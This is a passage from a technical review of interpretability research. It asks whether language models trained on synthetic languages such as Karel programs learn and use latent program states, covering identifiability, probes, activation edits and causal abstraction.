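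Jin and Rinard see signs of some retrieval. The linear probe's accuracy on direction jumps by more than eight points at the sixth action. Direction depends only on the starting direction and the program, so the same combination probably appeared in training. Accuracy on position instead falls almost steadily with depth. They take this as a sign that the model is executing the program and accumulating small errors.

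Both patterns have other possible explanations. Six actions is also the shortest length at which a training program can end, so the trained model probably ends many of its programs there. If the program is correct, its final state is in the prompt, and the jump may come from that grid rather than memory. For position, the probe predicts the robot's offset from its starting cell, so "has not moved" is a good guess early on. In random programs, that guess is right at least 80% of the time after one action and about 26% after six. The linear probe's lead over this guess therefore grows from 5 points to about 35, even as the probe's accuracy falls. The comparison is rough because the model wrote the probed programs itself and may use `move` more often than random programs do, but falling accuracy alone does not show that errors accumulate.

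The retrieval test concerns where the model could have got its information. It does not show whether the probe computes the states from a record of the actions, or whether the text determines the first five states.

### Different states behind the same text

The interpreter's value for an intermediate state is correct by definition, since the computer passed through that state. But a learner that has only the text may find other explanations that fit equally well. Two SCMs are observationally equivalent if they produce the same text.

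In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard give an example with two reinterpreted actions:

- putMarker makes the robot jump to a random location.
- turnRight makes it return to its last position, put down a marker and then turn right.

Suppose the robot starts at (2,2) facing east and the program begins with putMarker, turnRight.

| After | True semantics | Rival semantics |
|---|---|---|
| start | (2,2), east | (2,2), east |
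| putMarker | (2,2), east, with a new marker | a random cell, with no new marker |
| turnRight | (2,2), south, with a new marker | (2,2), south, with a new marker |

The two explanations agree from the second action on. If this program were the whole corpus, no learner could determine which one was true, and a probe for the robot's position after putMarker would test the model on something it could not have learned.

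A larger corpus rules out this rival, because one random program in five ends with putMarker and the final grid then shows that the robot has stayed where it was. A more limited rival would still fit the corpus. In it, putMarker makes the robot jump only during the first five steps, and the next action, whatever it is, first takes the robot back and puts down the marker. Every training program has at least six actions, so the robot is always back in its proper place when the final grid is printed.

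### Bound and free values

Jin and Rinard turn this into a definition. Let 𝓜 be a hypothesis class, the set of SCMs under consideration, all with the same variables. Let 𝓜_train be the members of 𝓜 that generate the training data. Let e be an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, here a starting grid and a program, and let v_M(e) be the value of the latent variable v in the SCM M under e.

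- The value of v at e is free if two members of 𝓜_train, M and M', have v_M(e) ≠ v_M'(e).
- Otherwise, the value is bound.

Boundness is a property of a variable's value for a particular program, so the robot's position after three actions could be bound for one program and free for another. Adding data can only remove SCMs from 𝓜_train, so it can make free values bound, while enlarging the class of SCMs can make bound values free.

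An ideal learner can deduce a bound value from the corpus and the hypothesis class. If a value is free, a learner can arrive at the interpreter's value only by preferring one of the explanations consistent with the corpus to the others, and missing that value is not a failure to learn from the text.

### The same problem in causal representation learning

A latent variable is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, perhaps apart from harmless changes such as a different unit of measurement. Research on causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as images, has produced many results on when these variables are identifiable.

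Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a negative one. They consider data generated from several independent hidden factors. For any such set of factors, there are infinitely many other sets that have the same distribution and produce the same data, but in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. The simplest case has two independent standard normal variables, z_1 and z_2. The mixtures

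u = (z_1 + z_2) / √2 and v = (z_1 − z_2) / √2

are also independent standard normal variables. A generator that draws u and v, converts them back to z_1 and z_2 and then draws a picture produces exactly the same collection of pictures. Nothing in the pictures favours z_1 and z_2 over u and v.

In practice, a learning method might still tend to learn the right factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors. They concluded that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions.

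*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) describes what such assumptions can achieve. If the number of storks in a region is correlated with its birth rate, the storks may bring the babies, the babies may attract the storks, or economic development may affect both. Observations can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions. But if the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise, no model of the same form fits in the reverse direction, apart from exceptions such as a linear function with normally distributed noise. Restricting the functions in the SCM can thus reveal which variable is the cause. Interventions and data from different environments can also help, and which variables a learner can recover depends on which of these it has.

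Karel is easier in one respect, because its printed grids are states of the same kind as the hidden ones, whereas pictures never show z_1 or z_2 directly. A probe can also work despite some ambiguity. If a model stored every state as its mirror image, a suitable probe could learn from labelled examples to reverse the mirroring. But if the model stored states from the rival in which the robot jumps to a random cell, no recoding of that cell would give the true position.

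### Four measurements

Jin and Rinard classify states s_6 to s_10 as bound, because training texts show states at these depths as final grids. They classify s_1 to s_5 and s_11 to s_15 as free. A probe can be trained on either group and tested on either group, which gives four measurements.

| Name | Probe trained on | Probe tested on | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive knowledge | bound | bound | How well a probe can read values that the corpus settles |
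| Inductive bias | bound | free | Whether what the probe learned on settled values carries over to unsettled ones |
| Deductive bias | free | bound | Whether what the probe learned on unsettled values agrees with the settled ones |
| Inductive knowledge | free | free | How well a probe can read values that the corpus leaves open |

The probe that measures inductive knowledge is trained on labels from the group on which it is tested, so it can learn from them which of the possible values is the interpreter's. The probe that measures bias is trained only on bound values. If it still predicts free values correctly, the activations must represent both groups in similar ways, as one would expect if the model updated a single description of the grid after each action.

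The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues has a similar name to Jin and Rinard's method, but it adapts the language model itself to new data. Jin and Rinard leave the model fixed and test how a separate classifier extrapolates.

All four mediated measurements were positive relative to the rotation baseline, so the training corpus contributed to accuracy on free values as well as bound ones.

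### When higher accuracy goes with a smaller effect

The two measurements of knowledge rank differently by raw accuracy than by the mediated measurement. The figures below are approximate, and the accuracy on the rotation is the difference between the two values that Jin and Rinard report.

| Measurement | Probe | True semantics | Rotation | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive knowledge (free) | One hidden layer | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
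| Inductive knowledge (free) | Two hidden layers | 58% | 51% | 7 points |
| Deductive knowledge (bound) | One hidden layer | 48% | 36% | 12 points |
| Deductive knowledge (bound) | Two hidden layers | 51% | 36% | 15 points |

Free values seem to be easier to predict than bound ones under either semantics. The probes are much better at predicting them even under the rotation, which was not used to generate the corpus. The higher raw accuracies for free values therefore do not show that the model represents them better than bound values, which the corpus constrains more.

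Most of the free states come early in a program, which probably explains this. The test programs have 1 to 15 actions. If all lengths are equally common, about 81% of the free states are among the first five, because shorter programs have no later states. After one random action, the robot has not moved in at least four cases out of five, whichever semantics applies. A probe can exploit this with little information from the language model, and subtracting the accuracy on the rotation removes much of the advantage.

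Early states also make it harder to tell which semantics the model was trained on. Only move changes the robot's position under the true semantics, and only turnLeft does under the rotation, so the two sets of position labels are identical until a program uses one of these actions. The chance that a random program has used neither is 60% after one action but only 5% after six.

Jin and Rinard conclude that higher raw accuracy does not necessarily mean that the language model does the task better. Similarly, the mediated measurements of twelve points on bound values and four on free ones do not show that the model represents bound values three times as well. Each positive value is evidence about its own group, but their sizes are not directly comparable because the two semantics differ more in one group of states than in the other.

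### Did the corpus contain every combination?

A simple count shows that a million training samples can't cover every combination of starting grid and program of the relevant lengths. Jin and Rinard assume that they do, and the split into bound and free values depends on this assumption.

There are 5^n programs with n actions. If a corpus of a million programs is divided equally among the five lengths, each length gets 200,000 random draws. The expected share of programs of that length that appear at least once is close to

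1 − exp(−200,000 / 5^n)

The corpus probably had only half a million programs, so the table includes both sizes.

| Length | Possible programs | Share seen, 1 million samples | Share seen, half a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 92% | 72% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 40% | 23% |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 2% | 1% |

The training text contained nearly all six-action programs, but at least 98% of ten-action programs never appeared, so it never showed s_10 for those programs from any starting grid.

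The starting grids are a much bigger problem. Even if we ignore the number of markers in each cell, an 8 by 8 grid with a robot and any arrangement of obstacles, markers and empty cells has about 3 × 10^32 possible forms, so a random test grid has almost certainly never appeared in training with any program. If we take the definition literally, almost no test value is bound unless the hypothesis class also specifies how results carry over from one grid to another.

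Learning the robot's direction requires little generalisation because direction depends only on where the robot faced at the start and which turns followed. A model could therefore learn it from six-action programs without seeing every grid. Position depends on the obstacles near the robot's path. The model must generalise in either case, for bound values as well as free ones.

Jin and Rinard also describe the corpus inconsistently. They first give the program lengths as 6 to 10 and later as 5 to 9, but in the same passage they list s_6 to s_10 as the states that appear as final grids. That list and the description in *Emergent Representations* both fit lengths of 6 to 10, so "5 and 9" is probably a slip. If 5 to 9 were correct, s_5 would be bound and s_10 would be free.

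### Which explanations are allowed?

Even with perfect coverage, the split would depend on the hypothesis class. Jin and Rinard use the class of all acyclic SCMs over the given variables. The following analysis, which is not theirs, suggests that their split fits neither this class nor the most natural narrower one.

The class of all acyclic SCMs includes a rival in which the robot moves arbitrarily until the last action, which puts it where the true semantics would. This requires arrows from later actions to earlier states and from the starting grid to the final state, but the graph still has no cycles. The rival produces exactly the same texts but gives s_6 a different value in every program of seven or more actions. The training text therefore determines s_6 in a six-action program, where it is the final state, but not in longer programs.

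Jin and Rinard's split requires each state to depend only on the starting grid and the actions so far. The final grids of six-action programs then determine s_6 in longer programs too. The first five states remain undetermined because the class still allows the rules to change from step to step.

| What the class requires | s_1 to s_5 | s_6 to s_10 | s_11 to s_15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an acyclic graph | free | free, except in final states | free |
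| No influence from later actions | free | bound | free |
| The same rule at every step | bound | bound | bound |

The table assumes perfect coverage. Its last row is the most surprising, since no text shows the result of a single action. But suppose that every step applies the same rule f to the current state and the next action, and that the printed grids show the whole state. Take any starting grid s_0 and any action a, and consider two programs:

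- turnLeft three times, then turnRight three times
- the same six actions followed by a

The six-action program returns to s_0 because its turns cancel. The seven-action program therefore applies a to s_0 in its last step, and its final grid is f(s_0, a). Any rival that uses one rule throughout and reproduces both texts must give f(s_0, a) the same value. This determines the result of a single action on every grid, and applying the rule repeatedly determines all later states, including s_11 to s_15.

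Karel meets the second condition only approximately, because the robot hides the markers in its own cell. A contrived rival SCM could use the hidden number of markers to count steps and behave differently after the fifth. Still, an ordinary assumption can do much to determine the robot's position and direction. Jin and Rinard's own SCM repeats a single mechanism, so it most naturally belongs to the class in the third row.

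If a learner makes that assumption, the measurements on "free" values test whether it applies the rules at depths the corpus never shows, not whether it guesses something the corpus leaves open. A positive result would still be informative, but calling it "inductive" would be misleading.

### What recent results add about rules and actions

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, studied systems in which a known rule changes a hidden state at each step and every state produces an observation. They proved that the observations determine the hidden states up to transformations that commute with the rule, meaning that applying the transformation and then the rule gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order. If there are several rules, the transformation must commute with all of them. In Karel, rotating the whole grid by 90 degrees commutes with all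 five actions, but mirroring it does not, because mirroring swaps left and right turns. The printed starting grid also rules out the rotation by showing which way is north.

When the learner knows only a class of possible rules, Ahuja and colleagues found another source of ambiguity, which they call imitation. One rule can imitate another if transforming the state, applying the first rule and undoing the transformation gives the same result as the second rule. For example, turnLeft and turnRight imitate each other when the transformation is a mirror reflection. Enlarging the class can therefore create new ambiguities, although they show that it sometimes removes them when there are several rules.

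How the actions in the data were chosen also matters. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, distinguish recovering the hidden state from recovering how actions change it. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, recovering the effects of actions requires that the actions still vary in every direction once the state is known. If a robot always turned left at a wall, the data would never show what happens when it turns right there. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), the state of a simulated system was identifiable from random-walk data, but not from data produced by a policy pursuing a goal, which kept the system in a small part of its range. Karel's random programs help here because every action is equally likely in every state.

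None of this guarantees that a neural network will prefer one rule for every step to a different rule for each. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a reason why it might. Two solutions can fit the data equally well but differ in complexity, which the paper measures by degree, roughly the largest number of input bits that a function combines in one term. For a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than first recovering the latent variables. With many tasks, a shared representation becomes simpler once the total reduction in degree exceeds d^2, where d is the number of latent bits. A Karel model makes six to ten predictions per program that could share a representation of the state. But the theorem describes an ideal learner that minimises degree, and nobody has shown that training a transformer on Karel does so.

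## Does the model use the states that a probe can read?

The claim that a language model represents the robot's direction can mean that a probe can decode the direction from the model's activations. It can also mean that training put the direction there, so the same probe would do worse on a model trained under different rules. Or it can mean that the model uses the direction, so changing the represented value would change the actions the model writes.

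Jin and Rinard's probe accuracies are evidence about whether the program state can be decoded, and their comparison with alternative semantics is evidence about the effect of training. They did not edit any activations, so their experiments don't show whether the model uses the state. A network can carry information in one part of its activations while its later layers read only another part.

### Criteria for a world model

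Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these distinctions into conditions. They split a network into two stages, one that computes activations from the input and one that computes the output from those activations. The activations contain a world model M if M is a simplified description of the world behind the data and a simple function can compute M from the activations. Researchers must decide beforehand what counts as simple, for example by allowing only linear functions. The last column below, which is not from the paper, applies the conditions to Karel.

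| Term | Condition | Karel |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simple function reads M from the activations | Holds approximately, since the probes make errors |
| Learned | No equally simple function reads M from the input | Likely for direction, because a linear probe did no better than chance before training |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads M from the output | Likely, because the probabilities of the next action don't reveal the robot's cell |
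| Causal | M determines some aspect of the output | Untested |
| Causally complete | M determines the whole output | Impossible for the three probed features alone, because the next action also depends on the final grid and the step count |

The condition for "learned" is hard to meet because counts of which words occur together are enough to give a rough linear model of some social and geographic facts. Finding the same facts in a network's activations may therefore reveal little about what the network has computed.

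Their example of a causal but incomplete world model is a single neuron in a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracks whether the review is favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed this value at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron affects the sentiment of the text but does not determine which character comes next.

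### How an edit tests use

Editing the activations imitates the intervention do(X = x) in the SCM. Researchers keep the input text fixed, change the represented value of X, let the network finish its computation, and compare the output with the SCM's prediction for the new value.

For example, the robot on a line has four steps to get from 0 to +2. After left-right, an ideal predictor gives "right" a probability of 1. If a researcher then edits the model's activations so that they represent the robot at +2 instead of 0, the model's probability of "right" should fall to 1/2, as it does after right-right. If it does, the model uses the represented position in its prediction.

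The same reasoning gives exact predictions for Karel, because the formula that counts surviving completions works for any current state, including an edited one. But in the corpus with five grids per program, an edit that moves the robot on only one grid might leave no program that solves all five, so the researcher would have to choose edits that leave at least one solution.

Researchers can edit the activations in several ways. Activation patching replaces some of them with those from a run on a different input. Another method adjusts the activations in small steps until a probe reads the desired value from them. Researchers can also shift the activations by a fixed amount along one direction, or remove their component along that direction. Removal is the least informative of these methods, because it shows whether the output gets worse but not whether it follows the SCM.

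Failed edits are hard to interpret. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a transformer may write a variable at several layers and read it at several others, so an effective edit may have to change the variable at all of those layers. A Karel model could also recompute the true state from the list of actions instead of using the edited one.

A successful edit can also mislead, because it may produce activations that never occur when the model processes real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2026) distinguishes harmless cases, in which the unnatural part of the activation has no effect on behaviour, from "pernicious" ones, in which it activates normally dormant pathways. In the pernicious cases, the output changes for reasons unrelated to how the model usually works. An output that matches the SCM's numerical prediction is therefore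 stronger evidence that the model uses the state than an output that merely changes.

The best-known early test of this kind used Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and others introduced in 2022 and trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They used probes to recover the state of the board, which is not included in the lists, from the model's activations. They then edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predictions shifted toward moves legal on that board.

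Researchers later disagreed about how much of the model's behaviour the board explains. According to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, two follow-up studies from 2023 (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg; Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang) indicate that the network also relies on various brittle heuristics. Vafa and colleagues found that adapted Othello models tend to group boards by their legal next moves, which also suggests this. These results are compatible with the successful edits, which show that the represented board affects predictions but not that every prediction depends on it.

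### Editing a represented SCM

In the Karel corpus, the rules are the same for every program and the states vary. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, instead trained a transformer on text about thousands of SCMs with different rules. Each SCM has four variables and the form

V_j := U_j + w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij V_i

where U_j is normally distributed noise, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the effect of V_i on V_j. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 different SCMs.

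The text refers to each SCM by an arbitrary four-letter code and contains two types of string. A data string gives the code, up to two interventions, and one noisy sample of the four variables. An inference string gives the code, some observations, up to two interventions, and the answer to a counterfactual question about what the variables would have been if someone had intervened in a case already observed.

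To answer a counterfactual question, one first uses the observations to work out the noise, then applies the intervention and recalculates. Suppose V_2 := U_2 + V_1, and we observe V_1 = 1.0 and V_2 = 0.8. Then U_2 = −0.2, so if V_1 had been set to −2.0, V_2 would have been −2.2.

For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs, the training text contained only data strings. It included about 3,000 noisy samples from each SCM, but no counterfactual questions about them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then tested the model on 10,000 questions. The table shows the average error in the predicted mean, next to the error from always guessing the overall average.

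| SCMs | Guessing the average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Data and inference strings in training | 2.340 | 0.017 |
| Data strings only | 2.237 | 0.016 |

Both of the model's errors are well below 0.1, the step between neighbouring numbers in the text. The model can't have memorised answers about the 1,000 held-out SCMs, because its training text contained none. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined what it had learned about each SCM from the data strings with a general method of counterfactual inference learned from the other SCMs.

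To look for the SCM inside the model, they trained linear probes to predict each weight from the activations at the last letter of the code. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The probe for w_11 reached about 100% in the middle layers, and the probe for w_12 peaked at 76%, but the probe for w_44 never exceeded 50%. The model must have much better information about w_44 than that, because questions about V_4 often depend on it and the model almost always answered them correctly. It may encode w_44 in a form that a linear probe misses, or compute it only at later tokens. So a probe's accuracy on a variable doesn't reliably show whether the model uses that variable.

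Butkus and Kriegeskorte then edited the represented SCM. In their example, the query includes observations of V_1 and V_4 and forces V_3 to be 0.9. They adjusted the activations in layer 3 until the decoder's reading of w_12, the effect of V_1 on V_2, changed from 0 to 1. The model's predictions for the four variables then matched the values calculated from an SCM with the same change. The test is demanding because the answer for V_2 should change while the answers for V_1 and V_3 stay the same.

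Oddly, the researchers changed the output in this example using a layer 3 linear probe that decoded w_12 correctly only about 40% of the time. Adjusting the activations to match the probe's target value may have moved them in a useful direction, even though that direction separates the weight's values poorly at that layer. One example also can't show how often such edits succeed.

A weight in this experiment corresponds to the semantics in Karel. Changing w_12 is like changing what `turnLeft` does, whereas editing an intermediate state is like turning the robot. A successful edit to a weight is evidence that the model uses a representation of the rule, but it doesn't show that the model computes the same intermediate values as the SCM when it applies the rule.

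### Causes behind the data and causes inside the model

Any such experiment involves two causal systems. One produced the text, and the other is the network, in which earlier activations cause later ones and finally the output. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) calls the first behind-data causality and the second within-model causality. The arrow from s_1 to s_2 in Karel is behind the data, and an arrow from one layer's activations to the next layer's is within the model.

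Researchers can easily confuse a causal model of the network with a causal model of the process that produced the text. For example, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) relates a GPT model's attention to a linear SCM with normally distributed noise, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes. Attention weights describe how the network combines tokens, so an SCM built from them primarily describes the network and may not describe what produced the text. Mohammadpour and Franke point out that in some experiments each token depends only on a token a fixed number of places earlier. In those experiments, an attention pattern that tracks these positions matches the true causal process by design.

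They separate the two systems by shuffling the text. Their SCM has three variables, each + or −. The parent X takes either value with equal probability, and each of its two children, Y_1 and Y_2, copies X's value with probability p. The generator draws all three values, converts each to a token and prints the tokens in random order, so a token's position is independent of its causal role.

This SCM has three versions, called contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each context has its own six tokens, one for each value of each variable. In one held-out context, the researchers excluded the parent from the training objective and from attention whenever it came after both children, so that the model never learned directly how to infer the parent from two children in that context. They trained 15 models for each choice of held-out context, 45 in all. Each model has two layers and 4,051 parameters.

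Bayes's rule gives the correct inference. It is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of + to the probability of −. One child contributes λ = log(p / (1 − p)), and the contributions of two children add. With p = 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Children seen so far | Log-odds of the parent | Probability that the parent is + |
|---|---|---|
| One + | λ | 80% |
| Two + | 2λ | 94% |
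| One + and one − | 0 | 50% |

By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the models were about ten times further from the correct probabilities in the held-out cases than on average, but still far closer than a random baseline. They correctly identified which variable was missing. When both children had the same value, the models' answers moved toward the correct value of 2λ but did not reach it.

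Mohammadpour and Franke traced how the models do this. After the attention step, one direction in the activations records which way the evidence points. It has only three values, for +, − and a tie, and is the same after one + child as after two. The final normalisation, just before the output, divides the activations by their size. Because they are smaller after two children than after one, this amplifies the evidence more after two. A researcher who looked for the full log-odds right after the attention step would not find them there, although the output reflects both the direction and the amount of evidence.

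Their edit tests a relationship between two predictions. If the model's belief about the parent changes, its prediction for the child it has not yet seen should change too, by an amount that depends on p. In terms of probabilities, Bayes's rule requires

2P(Y = +) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(X = +) − 1)

With p = 0.8, raising the probability of a + parent from 50% to 80% should raise the probability of a + child from 50% to 68%. Adding various amounts along the belief direction moved the two predictions together as the formula requires, most precisely in the contexts with the strongest dependence. The effect on the parent was also larger after two children than after one, in line with the normalisation step.

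This is better evidence of use than a change in a single prediction, because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to move two outputs along the right curve. But it doesn't show that the models represent X as the cause. A chain in which Y_1 causes X and X causes Y_2 can produce the same probabilities, and no learner could tell the two graphs apart from shuffled text. Unlike in Karel, the text sometimes prints the parent before the children, so the variable is not always latent.

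### Readable variables with little effect

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, in models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Their main task has 20 types of bracket, with at most ten open at once. As in Karel, a computer can calculate every hidden variable exactly.

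They examined three of these variables. The depth is the number of brackets currently open, so the depths after each bracket in ([{}]) are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which determines the type of the next closing bracket. The distance is how far apart two brackets are in the nesting tree.

Each model has two layers, with one attention mechanism per layer. The researchers measured how often a model chose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back, and the models scored between 98.2% and 100%. The table combines results from the main task and four harder versions. For depth and distance, it gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values.

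| Variable | Decodability | Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation 0.67 | Remove the probe's direction from the activations | None on the harder tasks |
| Distance | Correlation 0.35 | Remove the probe's eight main directions | −1.5 points |
| Top of the stack | Probe accuracy 100% | Remove the probe's direction | Much less than from blocking attention |
| Top of the stack | Over 98% of the second layer's attention, on average | Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 points |

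Blocking a randomly chosen attention connection lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Removing eight random directions from the activations lowered it by 48.5 points, far more than removing the eight that encode distance.

The effect also depends on where the researchers intervene. An attention mechanism compares a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at each earlier token, and attends most where the two match. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that attention probably uses this information to find the matching bracket. The other interventions may have had little effect partly because they came too late. The probes read the activations at the end of the second layer, after its attention has already retrieved the bracket.

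The measure of accuracy also limits the result for depth. Under the generating rules, depth affects the next token in only two situations. At depth 0 the sequence may end, and at the maximum depth the next token must be a closing bracket. In between, the probabilities depend only on the top of the stack. A test of which closing bracket the model chooses would not detect a model's use of depth to decide when a sequence can end. The SCM shows which outputs a variable should affect, and therefore where to look for the effect of an edit.

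Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment with English sentences, where a model had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject with other nouns in between. Blocking one attention connection reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth retrieved part of the information in its first layer, and blocking both layers made it fail too. Both tasks depend on finding a single earlier token. The researchers suggest that the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses might be smaller in tasks that combine several latent variables. Karel is such a task, because no single token gives the robot's position after several moves.

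### The model's steps need not be the generator's steps

The Karel interpreter computes the states one after another, but a network can compute them in another way. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a task in which each action rearranges a set of objects and the state is the resulting order. It compares several ways a transformer could track this order.

The sequential algorithm works like the interpreter and applies one more action in each layer. The associative algorithm first combines neighbouring actions into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, then groups of four into groups of eight. This works because the grouping makes no difference to the result:

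a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)

After l layers, the activations at a token summarise the effect of the last 2^l actions. Ten actions therefore take four layers instead of ten. Some of these summaries, such as the product a_2 a_3, describe how actions rearrange the objects from any starting order rather than a particular state.

Karel actions also combine in this way. On open ground, `turnLeft, move` takes the robot one cell to its original left and leaves it facing that way, whatever its starting cell and direction. A model could work out this combined effect before computing the robot's position. Obstacles make this harder because the combined effect then depends on what the robot runs into, and the model would have to represent every case. The permutation task has no obstacles, so its results may not carry over to Karel.

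Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the algorithms by the traces they should leave. With 16 actions, a model that used the sequential algorithm would have computed about 3 of the 16 states after three layers, while a model that used the associative algorithm would have computed about 8. They also ran a sequence with its first action changed, copied activations from the original run into it, and measured how much of the original prediction returned:

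recovery = (patched − changed) / (original − changed)

Each term is the difference between the log-probabilities of the original and changed answers. A recovery of 1 means the copied activations fully restore the original prediction. The layer at which information moves from earlier tokens to the last token differs between algorithms.

Models of various sizes and designs consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the associative algorithm. The other first determines whether the overall rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out some of the possible orders, and then uses associative grouping for the rest. Chance largely determined which method a model learned. The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the actions one by one, even where a transformer could in principle have done so.

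These results affect how researchers should design edits. In the associative algorithm, the state after eight actions combines a summary of the first four actions with a summary of the last four. Editing the represented state after the fourth action, at the right layer, would therefore change the final state, but editing the state after the seventh would not, because the network never uses it to compute the eighth. A probe could still read the state after every action perfectly. An experimenter who expected the network to compute each state from the previous one, as the SCM does, would edit the seventh state, see no effect on the eighth, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use states.

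The Karel experiments can't distinguish between these algorithms, because they average the activations over all layers, which hides the layer at which each state first appears. A model that combined actions in groups would still hold a state it could use to predict the next action, so it could meet the criterion for a causal world model without running programs one step at a time.

### How much freedom should the mapping have?

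Causal abstraction is a general framework for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. It requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that editing the activations has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. For Karel, the algorithm could be the SCM that produces the intermediate states, or one that combines actions into groups.

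To test whether a model uses a variable, researchers usually transform the model's activations so that one part corresponds to that variable, replace that part with its value from a second run, and reverse the transformation. They then check whether the model's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The share of matching outputs is called interchange intervention accuracy.

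Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this test becomes meaningless if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs lead to different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. Another is that the later layers can still produce every possible output. Roughly speaking, the transformation can then identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and produce new activations that lead to the desired output. Powerful probes have the same problem, but here it affects edits as well as readings.

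Their experiments confirm that this can happen in practice. In one task, a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Complex transformations reached 100% accuracy on language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of objects match, complex transformations exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks.

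One response is to allow only linear transformations, to which the proof does not apply. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly require a simple function in their definition of a world model. But allowing only linear transformations assumes that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. This leaves a choice between a test that misses some information and a test that any network can pass, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

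Their results suggest a partial answer. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the transformation needed may therefore be informative about a trained network even when the score alone is not. However, they know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

Synthetic corpora allow another check, which is not from their paper but follows the logic of latent causal probing. Researchers could fit the same kind of transformation to an untrained network and to an alternative semantics in which `turnLeft` moves the robot. A perfect score for the true semantics would mean little if the transformation did equally well in either case.

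How researchers find the representation they edit also matters. If they search for a transformation that makes edits succeed, success on similar edits may only show that the search was powerful enough. Mohammadpour and Franke found their belief direction by analysing activations from normal runs and edited it afterwards, with a single shift along one line. An edit this simple can do little of the Bayesian inference itself, so the agreement between the two predictions more likely comes from the network.

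## Does the method work beyond small synthetic languages?

Latent causal probing requires exact values for the latent variables, a model of the process that produced the training text, and a second version of that process for comparison. With ordinary code written by people, a researcher can still get exact values by running the program, but the other two requirements are much harder to meet.

### Exact states for ordinary code

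Python lets researchers trace a program line by line, but they have to decide how much of the computer's state to include, whereas in Karel the state is simply the grid. *CWM* (2025), which presents a language model trained partly on such traces, describes a tracer that records the local variables before and after each line but ignores global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to a file.

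Some programs also behave differently each time they run, for example because they read the clock. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) used a language model to add 15 to 25 statements to each code file that print parts of the program state. It then ran each file three times with the same random seeds and discarded the files with empty or inconsistent traces, about 75% of the total. The remaining files have exact labels but are probably simpler and more self-contained than code in general.

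The researcher then has to match states to positions in the text. In Karel this is easy, because the i-th action always produces s_i, but loops break this correspondence because one line can produce several states. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that starts with a = 3 and b = 4 and runs the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times. Each run sets a to the old value of b, and b to one more than the old value of a, so the pair (a, b) becomes (4,4), (4,5), (5,5) and then (5,6).

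In the loop version, this line appears once but produces four states, so `a` has no single value after it. The starting values also come later in the text, where the program calls the function, so a language model can't determine `a` from what it has read when it reaches the line. Chen and colleagues also wrote the program without a loop, repeating the line four times, so that each copy has one result, as in Karel.

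Branches cause a different problem because some of the code never runs. If a function returns 7 when x is at least 42 and 3 otherwise, and the program calls it with 55, the instruction to return 3 doesn't change the program's state. Comments, brackets and blank lines don't change it either. The label can therefore stay the same over hundreds of tokens, and measuring accuracy token by token then counts one correct prediction hundreds of times.

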